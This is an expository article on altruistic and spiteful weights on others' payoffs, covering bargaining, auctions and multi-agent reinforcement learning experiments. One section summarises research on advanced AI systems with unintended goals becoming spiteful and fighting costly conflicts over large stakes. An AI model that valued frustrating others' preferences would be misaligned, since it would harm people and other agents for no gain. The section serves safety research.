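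Hashidate also models agents that distrust their own estimate of how altruistic others are and protect themselves by shifting probability towards less altruistic opponents. The less confident they are, the larger the shift, and below a certain level of confidence cooperation breaks down. The derivation uses a simplified rule that treats a more altruistic opponent as a better reason to cooperate, which fits games where fear outweighs temptation. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma of this section, however, the cutoff weight for cooperating falls from 2/3 to 1/4 as an agent becomes more certain that the other will defect. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore cooperate if it were sure the other would defect, and defect if it were sure the other would cooperate.

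## What does a negative weight do?

A spiteful agent will give up some of its own payoff to lower another agent's. If both agents in a pair have the weight −s, with s positive, they maximise

V₁ = u₁ − su₂

V₂ = u₂ − su₁

Spite does not change behaviour in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because selfish agents already defect. It matters more where selfish agents would reach an agreement, as they often do in trade or bargaining.

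### Mild spite and zero-sum games

Adding the two lines gives V₁ + V₂ = (1 − s)(u₁ + u₂). At s = 1 this is zero at every outcome, so any game between two agents with weights of −1 is zero-sum. If one agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, the other prefers B to A equally strongly, so they have nothing to negotiate about. The two rescue robots that had to search the same site would value every outcome at 0 and would be indifferent between meeting and missing each other.

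In larger groups, a weaker negative weight is enough to make the game zero-sum. With three agents, the weight is −1/2 on each of the others. If three agents each put −1 on both of the others, a loss of 1 to everybody raises each agent's subjective utility by 1, so all three would welcome it. Two agents would each need a weight below −1 on the other to welcome the same loss.

With s between 0 and 1, two agents still have some interests in common. Suppose a trade would raise agent 1's payoff by g₁ and agent 2's by g₂. Agent 1 wants the trade if g₁ > sg₂, and agent 2 wants it if g₂ > sg₁. Both conditions hold only if both agents gain and each gains less than 1/s times as much as the other. At s = 0.5, the agents make a trade that brings one of them 3 and the other 2. They don't make a trade that brings them 3 and 1, because the second agent would rather give up its 1 than let the first have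 3. The second agent would accept the same trade if it got the 3 and the other got the 1, so it isn't refusing out of a taste for fairness.

Spite also makes cooperation harder to sustain in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it makes punishment easier to carry out. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and each agent answers any defection by defecting forever, cooperation lasts when δ is at least (2 + 3s)/(4 + s), where δ is how much an agent values a unit of utility in the next round compared with one now. This threshold is 0.5 for selfish agents (s = 0), 0.78 at s = 0.5 and 1 at s = 1. A spiteful agent's threat to punish is credible, but it deters a spiteful offender less because the punishment hurts both agents, and the offender's satisfaction at the other's loss offsets part of its own.

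Negative weights may benefit people outside the game. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm puts weight −s on the other's profit. In equilibrium each produces 1/(3 − s). Selfish firms (s = 0) produce 1/3 each, sell at a price of 1/3 and earn 1/9 each. At s = 0.5 the price falls to 0.2 and each firm earns 0.08, and at s = 1 the price is zero. Customers pay less because each firm produces more to reduce the other's profit.

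### Splitting a pie or fighting over it

An invented bargaining game shows how spite can turn a negotiation into a conflict. Two agents can divide a pie worth 1 or fight over it. If they fight, agent 1 wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole pie, and each agent loses c whatever the outcome. Agent 1's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − c, and agent 2's is 1 − p − c. If they settle, agent 1 gets x and agent 2 gets 1 − x.

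With a weight of −s, agent 1 values the two possibilities as follows:

Settling: x − s(1 − x) = (1 + s)x − s

Fighting: (p − c) − s(1 − p − c) = (1 + s)p − s − (1 − s)c

It accepts a settlement if the first line is at least as large as the second, which means

x ≥ p − c(1 − s)/(1 + s)

By the same reasoning, agent 2 accepts if x ≤ p + c(1 − s)/(1 + s). The settlements that both accept therefore form a range of width 2c(1 − s)/(1 + s), centred on p. The width is 2c if neither agent is spiteful, 2c/3 if both have s = 0.5, and zero at s = 1.

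The numerator is 1 − s because the agent subtracts s times the other agent's cost of fighting from its own. The denominator is 1 + s because any pie the agent takes from the other counts once as its own gain and s times as the other's loss. The negative weight therefore lowers the agent's effective cost of fighting and raises the value of the pie relative to that cost.

If s is below 1 and the agents agree about p, there is a settlement that both prefer to fighting. There may be no such settlement if each is slightly too confident of winning. Suppose that c = 0.1, agent 1 thinks it would win with probability 0.55, and agent 2 thinks agent 1 would win with probability 0.45.

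| Both agents' s | Width of the range if they agree about p | Least that agent 1 accepts | Most that agent 2 concedes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Settlement possible |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.517 | 0.483 | Fight |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Fight |

In general, the agents can settle only if their estimates of p differ by no more than the width of the range. Selfish agents can settle despite a disagreement of up to 0.2, but agents with s = 0.5 can do so only up to 0.067. With the disagreement of 0.1 in the table, the agents can no longer settle once s exceeds 1/3. Agents with a positive weight of 0.5 could settle despite a disagreement of up to 0.6.

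If only agent 1 is spiteful, with s = 0.5, any share between 0.517 and 0.55 still satisfies both agents, so they can avoid the fight, but on terms that favour the spiteful agent.

### Conflict between AI systems

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, make a similar argument about advanced AI systems. They worry that such systems may one day bargain over large stakes, some of them with goals their developers did not intend. They think developers who fail to give a system the right goals might still keep it from being spiteful. Agents tend to protect their preferences from change, so the benefit could last.

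A spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, because it values the other side's losses, and finds victory more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less. The first effect enters the numerator of the bargaining formula and the second enters the denominator. However, a spiteful agent also minds defeat more. In the bargaining game, the added reward of victory and the added pain of defeat cancel out in that an even chance of winning is still worth half the pie. But the harm from fighting seems smaller to the agent relative to the stakes.

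Macé and colleagues attribute costly conflict to agents taking risks when they are unsure how the other side bargains. Suppose that p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and agent 1 makes one final demand. It can ask for 0.5, which agent 2 will certainly grant, or for 0.6, which agent 2 may refuse, leading to a fight. Compared with the safe demand, a selfish agent gains 0.1 if agent 2 grants 0.6 and loses 0.1 if they fight, so it asks for 0.6 only if the chance of success is at least 1/2. A spiteful agent with s = 0.5 gains 0.15 from success and loses only 0.05 from a fight, so a 1/4 chance is enough for it to ask for 0.6.

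Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict, which also depend on how the other side responds. Suppose agent 2 makes a final offer and knows agent 1's weight. It will offer a share of 0.4 to a selfish agent 1 and 0.467 to a spiteful one with s = 0.5, because those are the smallest shares each would accept. Nobody fights in either case, and the spiteful agent gets a larger share than the selfish one.

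That advantage is also the main reason to worry about removing spite. An AI system that shares human values could receive worse offers once its rivals see that it has become less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may know little about the system's preferences or may already have committed to a bargaining position. They also think that reducing spite matters most when alignment has failed, in which case the system receiving worse offers does not share human values anyway. On balance, they consider efforts to reduce spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

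The effect of a negative weight depends largely on whether rivals can see it. If they can, they can adjust their offers, so spite benefits the agent and need not cause many fights. If they can't, spite gains the agent nothing in bargaining and leads to fights that the rivals did not anticipate. The case for removing a negative weight is therefore strongest when it is hidden. This analysis is theoretical, and Macé and colleagues do not measure spite in AI systems, but they point out that training might produce it by selecting agents for relative performance.

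Spite could also do damage without any bargaining failure. An agent that values harm for its own sake may cause it deliberately even when it has nothing else to gain. Spite between systems that share human values could also stop them from allying to deter systems that do not.

### General, vengeful and group spite

Macé and colleagues define spite more broadly than a negative weight, as an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences under at least some conditions. They distinguish a general desire to do this from vengefulness, which is a desire to harm agents that seem to have done wrong, and from spite towards members of a particular group.

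A constant weight can express general spite if the agent applies the same −s to everyone. Constant pairwise weights can also express group spite. For example, an agent that is hostile to one firm's robots and indifferent to the rest has a negative weight on each of those robots and zero on all others. This works only while the group's membership is fixed and the agent can tell who belongs to it.

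A fixed weight cannot represent vengefulness, because a vengeful agent may wish others well until one of them cheats it, and then want that one to suffer. With a permanent negative weight, it would harm innocent agents as readily as guilty ones, and with a weight of zero, it would never take revenge. An agent that punishes only to deter future offences is not vengeful in this sense. Vengefulness is easy to mistake for spite in data, and some of the refusals that Levine attributed to spite may have been retaliation for an insulting offer.

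It is unclear how common general spite is in people. Macé and colleagues say that a general, unconditional preference for imposing large losses on others is rare. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which estimates people's concern for others from their choices, finds that about a third of its sample prefer to make anonymous strangers worse off. It attributes the lower rates in earlier work partly to designs that could not separate altruism from social comparison. The two claims may be compatible, since many people might take a little money from a stranger without wanting to ruin anyone.

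The same estimates cast some doubt on whether the weight is constant. The linear formula has an exponent of 1, but the average exponent on altruism in the sample was about 1.34, so people reacted disproportionately strongly to large gifts.

### Spiteful bidding in auctions

Economists and computer scientists have worked out the effects of spite in most detail for auctions. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The winner's payoff is the value it places on the item minus the price, and everyone else's payoff is zero. A spiteful loser's subjective utility is therefore −s times the winner's payoff.

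Selfish bidders in a second-price auction should bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. A spiteful bidder can sometimes do better by bidding more. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder values the item at 5, another values it at 10, and both have s = 0.1. If both bid truthfully, the second wins at a price of 5 and the first has a subjective utility of −0.5. If the first bids 8 instead, the winner pays 8 and the first bidder's subjective utility rises to −0.2.

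Bidders don't usually know each other's values, so a bidder who tries this may win by accident and overpay. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, calculate how high bidders will bid when they all have the same s. Their simplest case has two bidders, each with a value v that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

One can find the first-price bid by asking what happens if a bidder raises its bid b slightly. Suppose the rival bids a fraction k of its own value. The bidder pays slightly more whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability b/k. In return, it now beats a rival whose value is just above b/k. It gains v − b from each such win, and it denies the rival a payoff of (1 − k)b/k, which it counts s times. The increases balance when

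b = (v − b) + s(1 − k)b/k

If both bidders offer the same fraction k of their value, then b = kv and the equation becomes k = (1 + s)(1 − k), so k = (1 + s)/(2 + s). Selfish bidders (s = 0) offer half of their value, and bidders with s = 1 offer two thirds.

In the second-price auction, the equilibrium bid is [(1 + s)v + s]/(1 + 2s), which is above the bidder's own value unless that value is 1. Bidders with low values overbid the most, because they will probably lose, and the losing bid sets the price the other bidder pays. At s = 0.5, a bidder who values the item at 0.2 bids 0.4, while one who values it at 0.8 bids 0.85.

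The following figures come from Morgan and colleagues' formulas for two bidders:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price bid | 0.5v | 0.6v | 0.67v |
| Second-price bid | v | 0.75v + 0.25 | 0.67v + 0.33 |
| Seller's average revenue, first-price | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Seller's average revenue, second-price | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Each bidder's average payoff, first-price | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
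| Each bidder's average payoff, second-price | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Spite transfers money from the bidders to the seller. The bidder with the higher value still wins, so the total gain is unchanged, but in a second-price auction at s = 0.5 the bidders lose half of what they would earn as egoists. The seller earns more in a second-price auction than in a first-price one because a losing bidder can directly raise the price the winner pays.

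*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) finds the same ranking for any degree of spite, provided that bidders still care at least a little about their own profit. If they care only about their rivals' losses, the two auctions again raise equal revenue. The paper also finds that telling bidders one another's values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions.

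An open auction with rising prices limits the effect of spite until near the end. While three or more bidders remain, a bidder who drops out does not set the final price, so in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues construct, bidders leave when the price reaches their own value. Once two remain, each knows that its exit will determine what the other pays, so both may keep bidding after the price passes their own value.

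When bidders differ in how spiteful they are, some value can be lost because, as Sharma and Sandholm point out, a very spiteful bidder can outbid a less spiteful one that values the item more. They also claim that first-price auctions can then raise more revenue than second-price ones, but their calculation is doubtful. Under their formulas, a bidder with spite of 0.9 bids up to 0.90 against a rival with spite of 0.1 that never bids above about 0.50. Any bid above that level is certain to win, so bidding more would only raise the price the bidder pays.

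### Evidence from real bidders

People in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than the standard theory predicts, in both first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions. Morgan and colleagues note that in a two-bidder first-price experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, bids rose by about 0.667 for each unit of value, which is what s = 1 predicts. But a common model of risk aversion predicts the same bids, because a cautious bidder also offers more to improve its chance of winning. First-price auctions alone therefore cannot distinguish spite from risk aversion.

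Second-price auctions are more informative, since risk aversion gives no reason to bid above one's value there. Morgan and colleagues also suggest having people bid against machines, which should weaken spite but leave risk aversion unchanged. *Spite vs. risk* reports an experiment with a second-price auction in which losers also pay. The two theories predict different bids in this format, and the paper finds spite the more convincing explanation. A constant weight may still be too simple. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models bidders who know one another's values. Those with low values overbid out of spite, and those with high values respond by bidding less. The paper's experiment broadly supports this model.

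Outside the laboratory, motives are harder to establish. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which the telecoms group Cellcom paid 30 per cent more than its rival Pelephone for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the others had chosen to hurt his company, and a court rejected its appeal. Even if he was right, the rivals may have been acting out of self-interest, because a competitor that overpays has less money to compete with later. Their weights look negative if one counts only the payoffs from the auction, but may be zero if one includes later profits.

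Aradhye and colleagues ask whether a seller can auction a single item without giving bidders an opportunity for spite. They consider a very mild form of spite, in which a bidder harms others only when doing so costs it nothing. If truthful bidding must be an equilibrium and never leave a bidder with a loss, the only safe design is to approach the bidders in a fixed order and offer each the item at a price set in advance. Losers then can't influence what the winner pays. However, the seller can't treat the bidders alike or guarantee that the item goes to the highest bidder, because the only safe design with either property is never to sell.

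Even when prices are fixed, a bidder with a constant negative weight may buy an item at a loss to keep another bidder from gaining. Suppose the price is 0.5 for everyone, the first bidder values the item at 0.45 and has s = 0.5, and it knows that the next bidder values the item at 0.9. The first bidder would lose 0.05 by buying, but if it declined, the next bidder would gain 0.4, which the first bidder counts as a loss of 0.2, so it buys.

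## How are the weights built into learning agents?

The agents in the earlier examples knew every payoff in the table and could calculate their best responses. A learning agent starts without knowing the rules and learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents learn in the same environment at the same time, each from its own reward signal. The designer gives an agent a weight on the others by adding their payoffs, multiplied by that weight, to its reward signal. Researchers call this reward mixing or reward sharing.

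### One training step

Many experiments in this field use a video game called Cleanup. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard, but apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river. Agents get no reward for cleaning the river and have to leave the orchard to do it. Selfish learners rarely clean, so they end up with almost no apples.

Suppose three agents play Cleanup, each with a weight of 0.5 on each of the others. One step of training might go like this:

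1. Each agent's policy, a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action, picks an action. Agent 1 cleans while agents 2 and 3 each eat an apple.
2. The environment pays the agents 0, 1 and 1.
3. The training program mixes these payoffs. Agent 1's reward is 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, and the other two each get 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 1.5.
4. A second network, the critic, has predicted how much reward each agent would collect from this point on. If an action leads to more than the critic predicted, the program makes that action more likely in future. If it leads to less, the program makes it less likely.

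Finally, the agent also counts later rewards, multiplying each by δ, a number slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With constant weights, agent 1's total of mixed rewards is its own total payoff plus half the total payoffs of the others. The program can therefore mix the payoffs at each step without tracking what each agent earned earlier. Formulas that compare the agents' payoffs don't have this property.

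The weights apply only during training. A trained policy chooses actions from its observations alone and no longer needs anyone's payoffs. It may not behave exactly as the weights imply, because learning can stop at a poor solution.

### What reward mixing requires

The training program must be able to read every agent's payoff. This is easy in a simulation, where one program runs the whole environment, and much harder among machines with different owners.

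The payoffs also need a common scale. Most experiments create one by rewarding all agents by the same rules. For example, any agent that eats an apple gets a reward of 1.

Finally, an agent needs to tell which of the others' gains it caused. Cleaning the river produces apples many steps later, and other agents eat them. The others also gain and lose for reasons unrelated to the agent, and these changes add noise to its mixed reward. If the payoffs of five agents vary independently and by the same amount, a mixed reward with weights of 1 has five times the variance of a selfish agent's reward. The agent would then need roughly five times as much experience to detect an effect of a given size, although a good critic can predict and remove some of the noise.

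### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

A positive weight can help even if only one agent has it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies pairs of agents that each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In the experiments, both agents receive 2 if both hunt, and a forager receives 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone receives g, which is below 1 and may be negative.

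Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability q. If the partner does hunt, joining it raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and the partner's by 2 − g, because the partner is no longer alone with the stag. If the partner forages, hunting costs the agent 1 − g and makes no difference to the partner. An agent with weight α therefore hunts if

q ≥ (1 − g) / [(1 + α)(2 − g)]

| Payoff for hunting alone | Required q at α = 0 | Required q at α = 1 |
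|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| −4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Agents that see their partner hunt become more confident that it will hunt again, so a pair whose beliefs start above these thresholds moves towards joint hunting, and a pair whose beliefs start below them moves towards foraging. A positive weight in either agent enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for stag hunts in general, and also that a large enough weight in one agent makes joint hunting the only outcome learning can settle on. But the weight may have to be very large. In the game above, the threshold reaches zero only for an agent that cares solely about its partner's payoff.

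Their experiments use selfish agents and agents with α = 1 (0.5 in their notation). They avoid higher weights because an agent might then give up more than its partner gains. When they trained pairs by trial and error, selfish pairs often settled on foraging. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee success. The prosocial agent benefits too, because it ends up hunting with a partner instead of foraging. A designer who cares only about her own agent's payoff may therefore do well to give it a positive weight. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a positive weight would hurt her agent, because a selfish partner would exploit it.

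Results with five agents depend on who interacts with whom. If four agents each play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly improves the outcome. If all five play with one another, even several prosocial agents may not help. Prosocial agents may also fail in a "weak link" game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that tries harder than the laziest member lowers its own payoff and helps nobody, so a prosocial weight gives it no reason to do so. Peysakhovich and Lerer also report that prosocial rewards helped in small grid games and in an Atari game that the agents learned from screen pixels.

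### Two formulas called social value orientation

The angle that psychologists call social value orientation corresponds to a constant weight, but the best-known use of the term in machine learning refers to something else. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target angle θ and penalise it when the actual division of payoffs departs from the target:

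V = own payoff − w × |θ − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own, and w sets the size of the penalty. Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a projection:

V = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × the others' average payoff

The projection is a constant-weight formula, equivalent to α = tan θ when there are two agents. The penalty is not, as one can see by holding an agent's own payoff at 1 and raising everyone else's. The figures below assume θ = 45°, w = 1 and angles in radians:

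| Others' average payoff | V with the penalty | V with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 7.78 |

With the projection, the agent is always better off when the others gain. With the penalty, it is better off only until their payoff matches its own. After that, its implied weight on their payoff changes from positive to negative, so it would rather they had less and resembles an agent that dislikes inequality. At 90°, the projection gives the agent's own payoff no weight, whereas the penalty still counts it in full.

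### Uniform and mixed populations

The 2020 experiments therefore do not test constant weights, but they are the main evidence on what happens when agents with different orientations learn together. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play 1,000-step episodes of two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, apples regrow only while at least one remains in their patch, so an agent that eats the last one destroys the patch for everybody.

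In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with all agents sharing an orientation of 0°, 45° or 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with orientations scattered around an average between 15° and 75°. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
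|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations at 90° produced a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so a few came to specialise in eating while the rest served them. Mixed populations with an average of 75° divided the apples far more equally, and in Cleanup their total was more than three times as high.

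McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed populations' better results to their diversity. Across all populations, median payoffs were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But the two kinds were not tested at the same range of orientations, and there was no uniform population at 75°. The striking result in Cleanup could therefore come from an average of 75° being better than 90°, with or without diversity. At 45°, where the averages match, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch and neither kind achieved anything in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with a high average, more varied orientations went with somewhat higher median payoffs in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup. The researchers also chose w by testing populations at 90°, which may have put populations at other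 orientations at a disadvantage.

The evidence that orientation changes individual behaviour is clearer. In the one successful mixed population examined for each game, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch, stayed further from other agents, and cleaned more of the river. They also left to clean while apples were still available. Overall, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target angles implied.

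### How people respond to a constant weight

The 2022 study uses the projection in a two-player game called Coins. Each player has a colour, and picking up any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's payoff by 2. Such a coin is worth 1 − 2α to an agent with weight α, so the agent should leave it alone if α is above 0.5, which corresponds to an angle above about 27°. Agents trained at 0° took every coin they could, and their combined payoff stayed around zero. Agents trained at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They collected fewer coins, but their combined payoff rose markedly.

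In three experiments, 501 people then played with these agents, some of which took random actions half of the time. In the first experiment, participants rated the 45° agents at 2.5 for warmth and the selfish agents at 0.75, on a five-point scale starting at 0. They also preferred the 45° agents as partners. In the third, they could play another round with the same agent or alone, and each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they chose the agent.

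Participants also earned more with the 45° agents, which could explain the preference by itself, but their warmth ratings predicted their choices better than their own scores did. Several people noticed that the agents were easy to exploit. One wrote that an agent seemed "easy to pick on", and others felt guilty about taking its coins. An agent with a constant weight cannot respond to such treatment by caring less about the person responsible.

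### Adding fairness to the weight

A constant weight can get a river cleaned and still leave one agent to do all the cleaning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, try to correct this by changing the shape of the formula. (The paper went online in July 2026, but its heading places it at a conference in 2022.) For two agents with positive payoffs, each maximises

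V = [a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own payoff. At ρ = 1 the formula is linear, with a constant weight of α = (1 − a)/a. (The text of the paper gives ρ = 0 as the value at which agents ignore inequality, but its formula gives ρ = 1.) Below 1, the weight depends on who has more:

α = [(1 − a)/a] × (own/other's)^(1 − ρ)

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent then puts a weight of 2.3 on the other's payoff if the two have equal payoffs, about 7 if it has four times as much as the other, and about 0.8 if it has a quarter as much. The weight shrinks when the other agent is ahead but never turns negative, so an agent would not harm a richer one just to reduce the gap.

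Unlike with a constant weight, the timing of payoffs now matters. Suppose agent 1 eats an apple in one step and agent 2 eats one in the next. If the program applied the formula to each step separately, both steps would count as very unequal outcomes, and agent 1's rewards would add up to only 0.17. The formula gives 1 when applied to the totals. Wei and colleagues therefore use the sum of each agent's future payoffs. A linear formula with the same a gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 whether it is applied to each step or to the totals.

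They trained pairs of agents ten times with each method in a hard version of Cleanup, where cleaning fails half the time:

| What the agents maximise | Runs in which both cleaned | Combined payoff per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both payoffs (α = 1) | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Own payoff, less a penalty for inequality | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

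The table may make constant weights look worse than they are, because agents using the combined formula also put much more weight on the other agent's payoff than the α = 1 agents do. A better comparison holds a at 0.3 and changes only ρ. When Wei and colleagues made the agents care more about fairness by lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2, the amount of cleaning did not change significantly, but the agents shared the work and the apples more equally. When they instead made the agents more altruistic by raising the weight on the other's payoff, the agents cleaned more, although at the highest weights one agent again did most of the work.

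In Harvest, a game much like HarvestPatch, the combined formula again gave the highest total, 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for the average of both payoffs. This comparison used only one random seed. Varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference in Harvest, probably because even selfish agents ended up with nearly equal payoffs.

The combined formula took longer to learn than the alternatives. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent receives misleading signals whenever the other agent's payoff changes for reasons unrelated to what the first agent did.

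### Learning without seeing the others' payoffs

All these methods use other agents' payoffs in an agent's training signal, though the agent would not normally see those payoffs outside a simulation. Cars from different manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose's *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) removes the need to see others' payoffs. Its agents see only one another's observations and actions. Each agent learns to predict its own payoff from its own observations and actions, then uses the same model to estimate what it would have received in another agent's place.

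In each round of training, the program records everyone's observations and actions but shows each agent only its own payoffs. The agent estimates the others' payoffs with its current model, adds the estimates to running totals, and uses these totals in place of the true payoffs in a social preference. It then updates its policy and critic before refitting the model to its own payoffs. For the first 20,000 steps, it ignores the others' payoffs while the model improves. It also stores its own past successes, because an agent that has been cleaning for a long time might otherwise forget the payoff from eating an apple.

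The simplest preference that Mohamed and colleagues test is a constant weight on the other agents' running totals. This weights their payoffs more heavily than it seems to, because each payoff stays in the total for several steps. If the total keeps 90 per cent of its value each step and δ is 0.99, each payoff counts about nine times, so a weight of 0.1 on the totals works like a weight of about 0.9 on the average payoff. They also test a penalty for inequality and a third formula under the name of social value orientation, which adds a multiple of the projection to the agent's own payoff. The weight this formula implies is always below tan θ, so the name and the angle together do not identify a formula in this literature.

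The estimates can enter the learning process in two places. One method adds the social preference to the reward, as in ordinary reward mixing. The other changes the policy update instead, making an action more likely if the other agents then do better than the critic expected. This second method rescales each agent's scores before combining them, so its weight is no longer an exchange rate between payoffs. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't maximise any fixed objective.

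The agents trained in three games, and each chosen setup was repeated with eight new random seeds. In Escape Room with five agents, a door opens only if three agents pull a lever. Those three lose 1 each, and the other two can then leave and earn 10 each. If two agents are already pulling, a third needs a weight of only 0.05 to join them, because it loses 1 and brings the others 20 in total. Pulling achieves nothing unless two others also pull, and selfish learners never learn to do it. Agents with a constant weight and estimated payoffs reached the best possible total of 17 when the weight entered the policy update, as did agents that saw the true payoffs.

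In Cleanup, agents that estimated the others' payoffs produced about as much as agents that were given the true payoffs. The highest total, 1,530 apples, came from agents with a constant weight on the others' true payoffs, but the poorest of the five received nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that combined estimates with a penalty for inequality produced about 12 per cent less and shared both the apples and the work almost equally. These agents also used the critic to predict how much the others would earn in future. Without this prediction, an agent that has just eaten looks better off than a cleaner for whom apples are about to grow.

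The estimates alone do not explain the more equal results. Agents that used the same estimates with a constant weight in the reward split into eaters and cleaners, just as agents with true payoffs did. The split was less sharp when the weight entered the policy update instead, though two agents still did most of the cleaning.

The method did less well in Commons Harvest, where seven agents must limit how much they eat and can fire a beam that lowers their own payoff by 1 and the target's by 50. With the constant weight in the policy update, agents using estimated payoffs produced twice as much as selfish ones, but agents that saw the true payoffs produced even more. Mohamed and colleagues think the large penalty for being hit dominated what the model learned. Most of the extra production under true payoffs went to a single agent.

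When each agent could see only part of the map, the constant weight in the policy update still worked, but the inequality penalty in the reward failed because the critic misjudged how well placed the other agents were.

An agent that estimates payoffs in this way applies its weight to the others' experiences as valued on its own scale, so it would not become ten times as altruistic if another agent's rewards were multiplied by ten. But it can no longer tell when another agent values things differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 to the rest. The agents still cooperated, but those that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. The same was true when the agents knew the true payoffs. A harder test would involve agents that want different things altogether, because an agent that likes apples would assume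 that the others do too, and its help could be worthless to those that don't.

### Weights that change during play

An agent can also adjust how much it shares according to how the others behave. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues) describes an algorithm called LASE, in which agents give away part of their reward at every step. How much agent 1 gives agent 2 depends on how much better agent 2's action was for agent 1 than the action agent 1 expected.

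For example, suppose that agent 1 predicts a future payoff of 6 for itself if agent 2 cleans and 2 if it does not. If agent 1 thinks the chance of cleaning is 25 per cent, it expects 3, so when agent 2 cleans, the predicted payoff is 3 more than expected. LASE divides this by 4, the difference between the best and worst cases, and agent 1 gives away 75 per cent of its reward. If agent 1 thinks the chance is 90 per cent, it gives away only 10 per cent. If the predicted payoff is lower than expected, it gives nothing.

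If two agents each give the other a share x of their payoff, each ends up with (1 − x) of its own payoff plus x of the other's, and behaves as if it put a weight of x/(1 − x) on the other's payoff. These shares differ from the usual weights because agent 1's weight on agent 2's payoff depends on the share agent 2 gives it. An agent that receives nothing has no reason to care about the other's payoff, however much it gives away.

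Kong and colleagues compare LASE with agents that have a constant weight of 1, which means they maximise the group's total payoff. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93 per cent of the time, while the constant-weight agents reached the maximum total. In this game, any constant weight above 1/6 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. The constant-weight agents also achieved higher totals in Coins, Cleanup and a game about clearing snow. LASE achieved a higher total only in a stag hunt where agents leave the game after their first catch and miss any later rewards. There, the constant-weight agents delayed hunting to keep collecting the group's rewards, and often ran out of time.

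LASE divided the rewards in Cleanup more equally, with an equality score of 0.80 compared with 0.50, but this score includes the rewards that agents gave each other. In the run that Kong and colleagues examine in detail, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. The others gave it training reward, which might mean little to the owner of a real machine unless it came with something of value.

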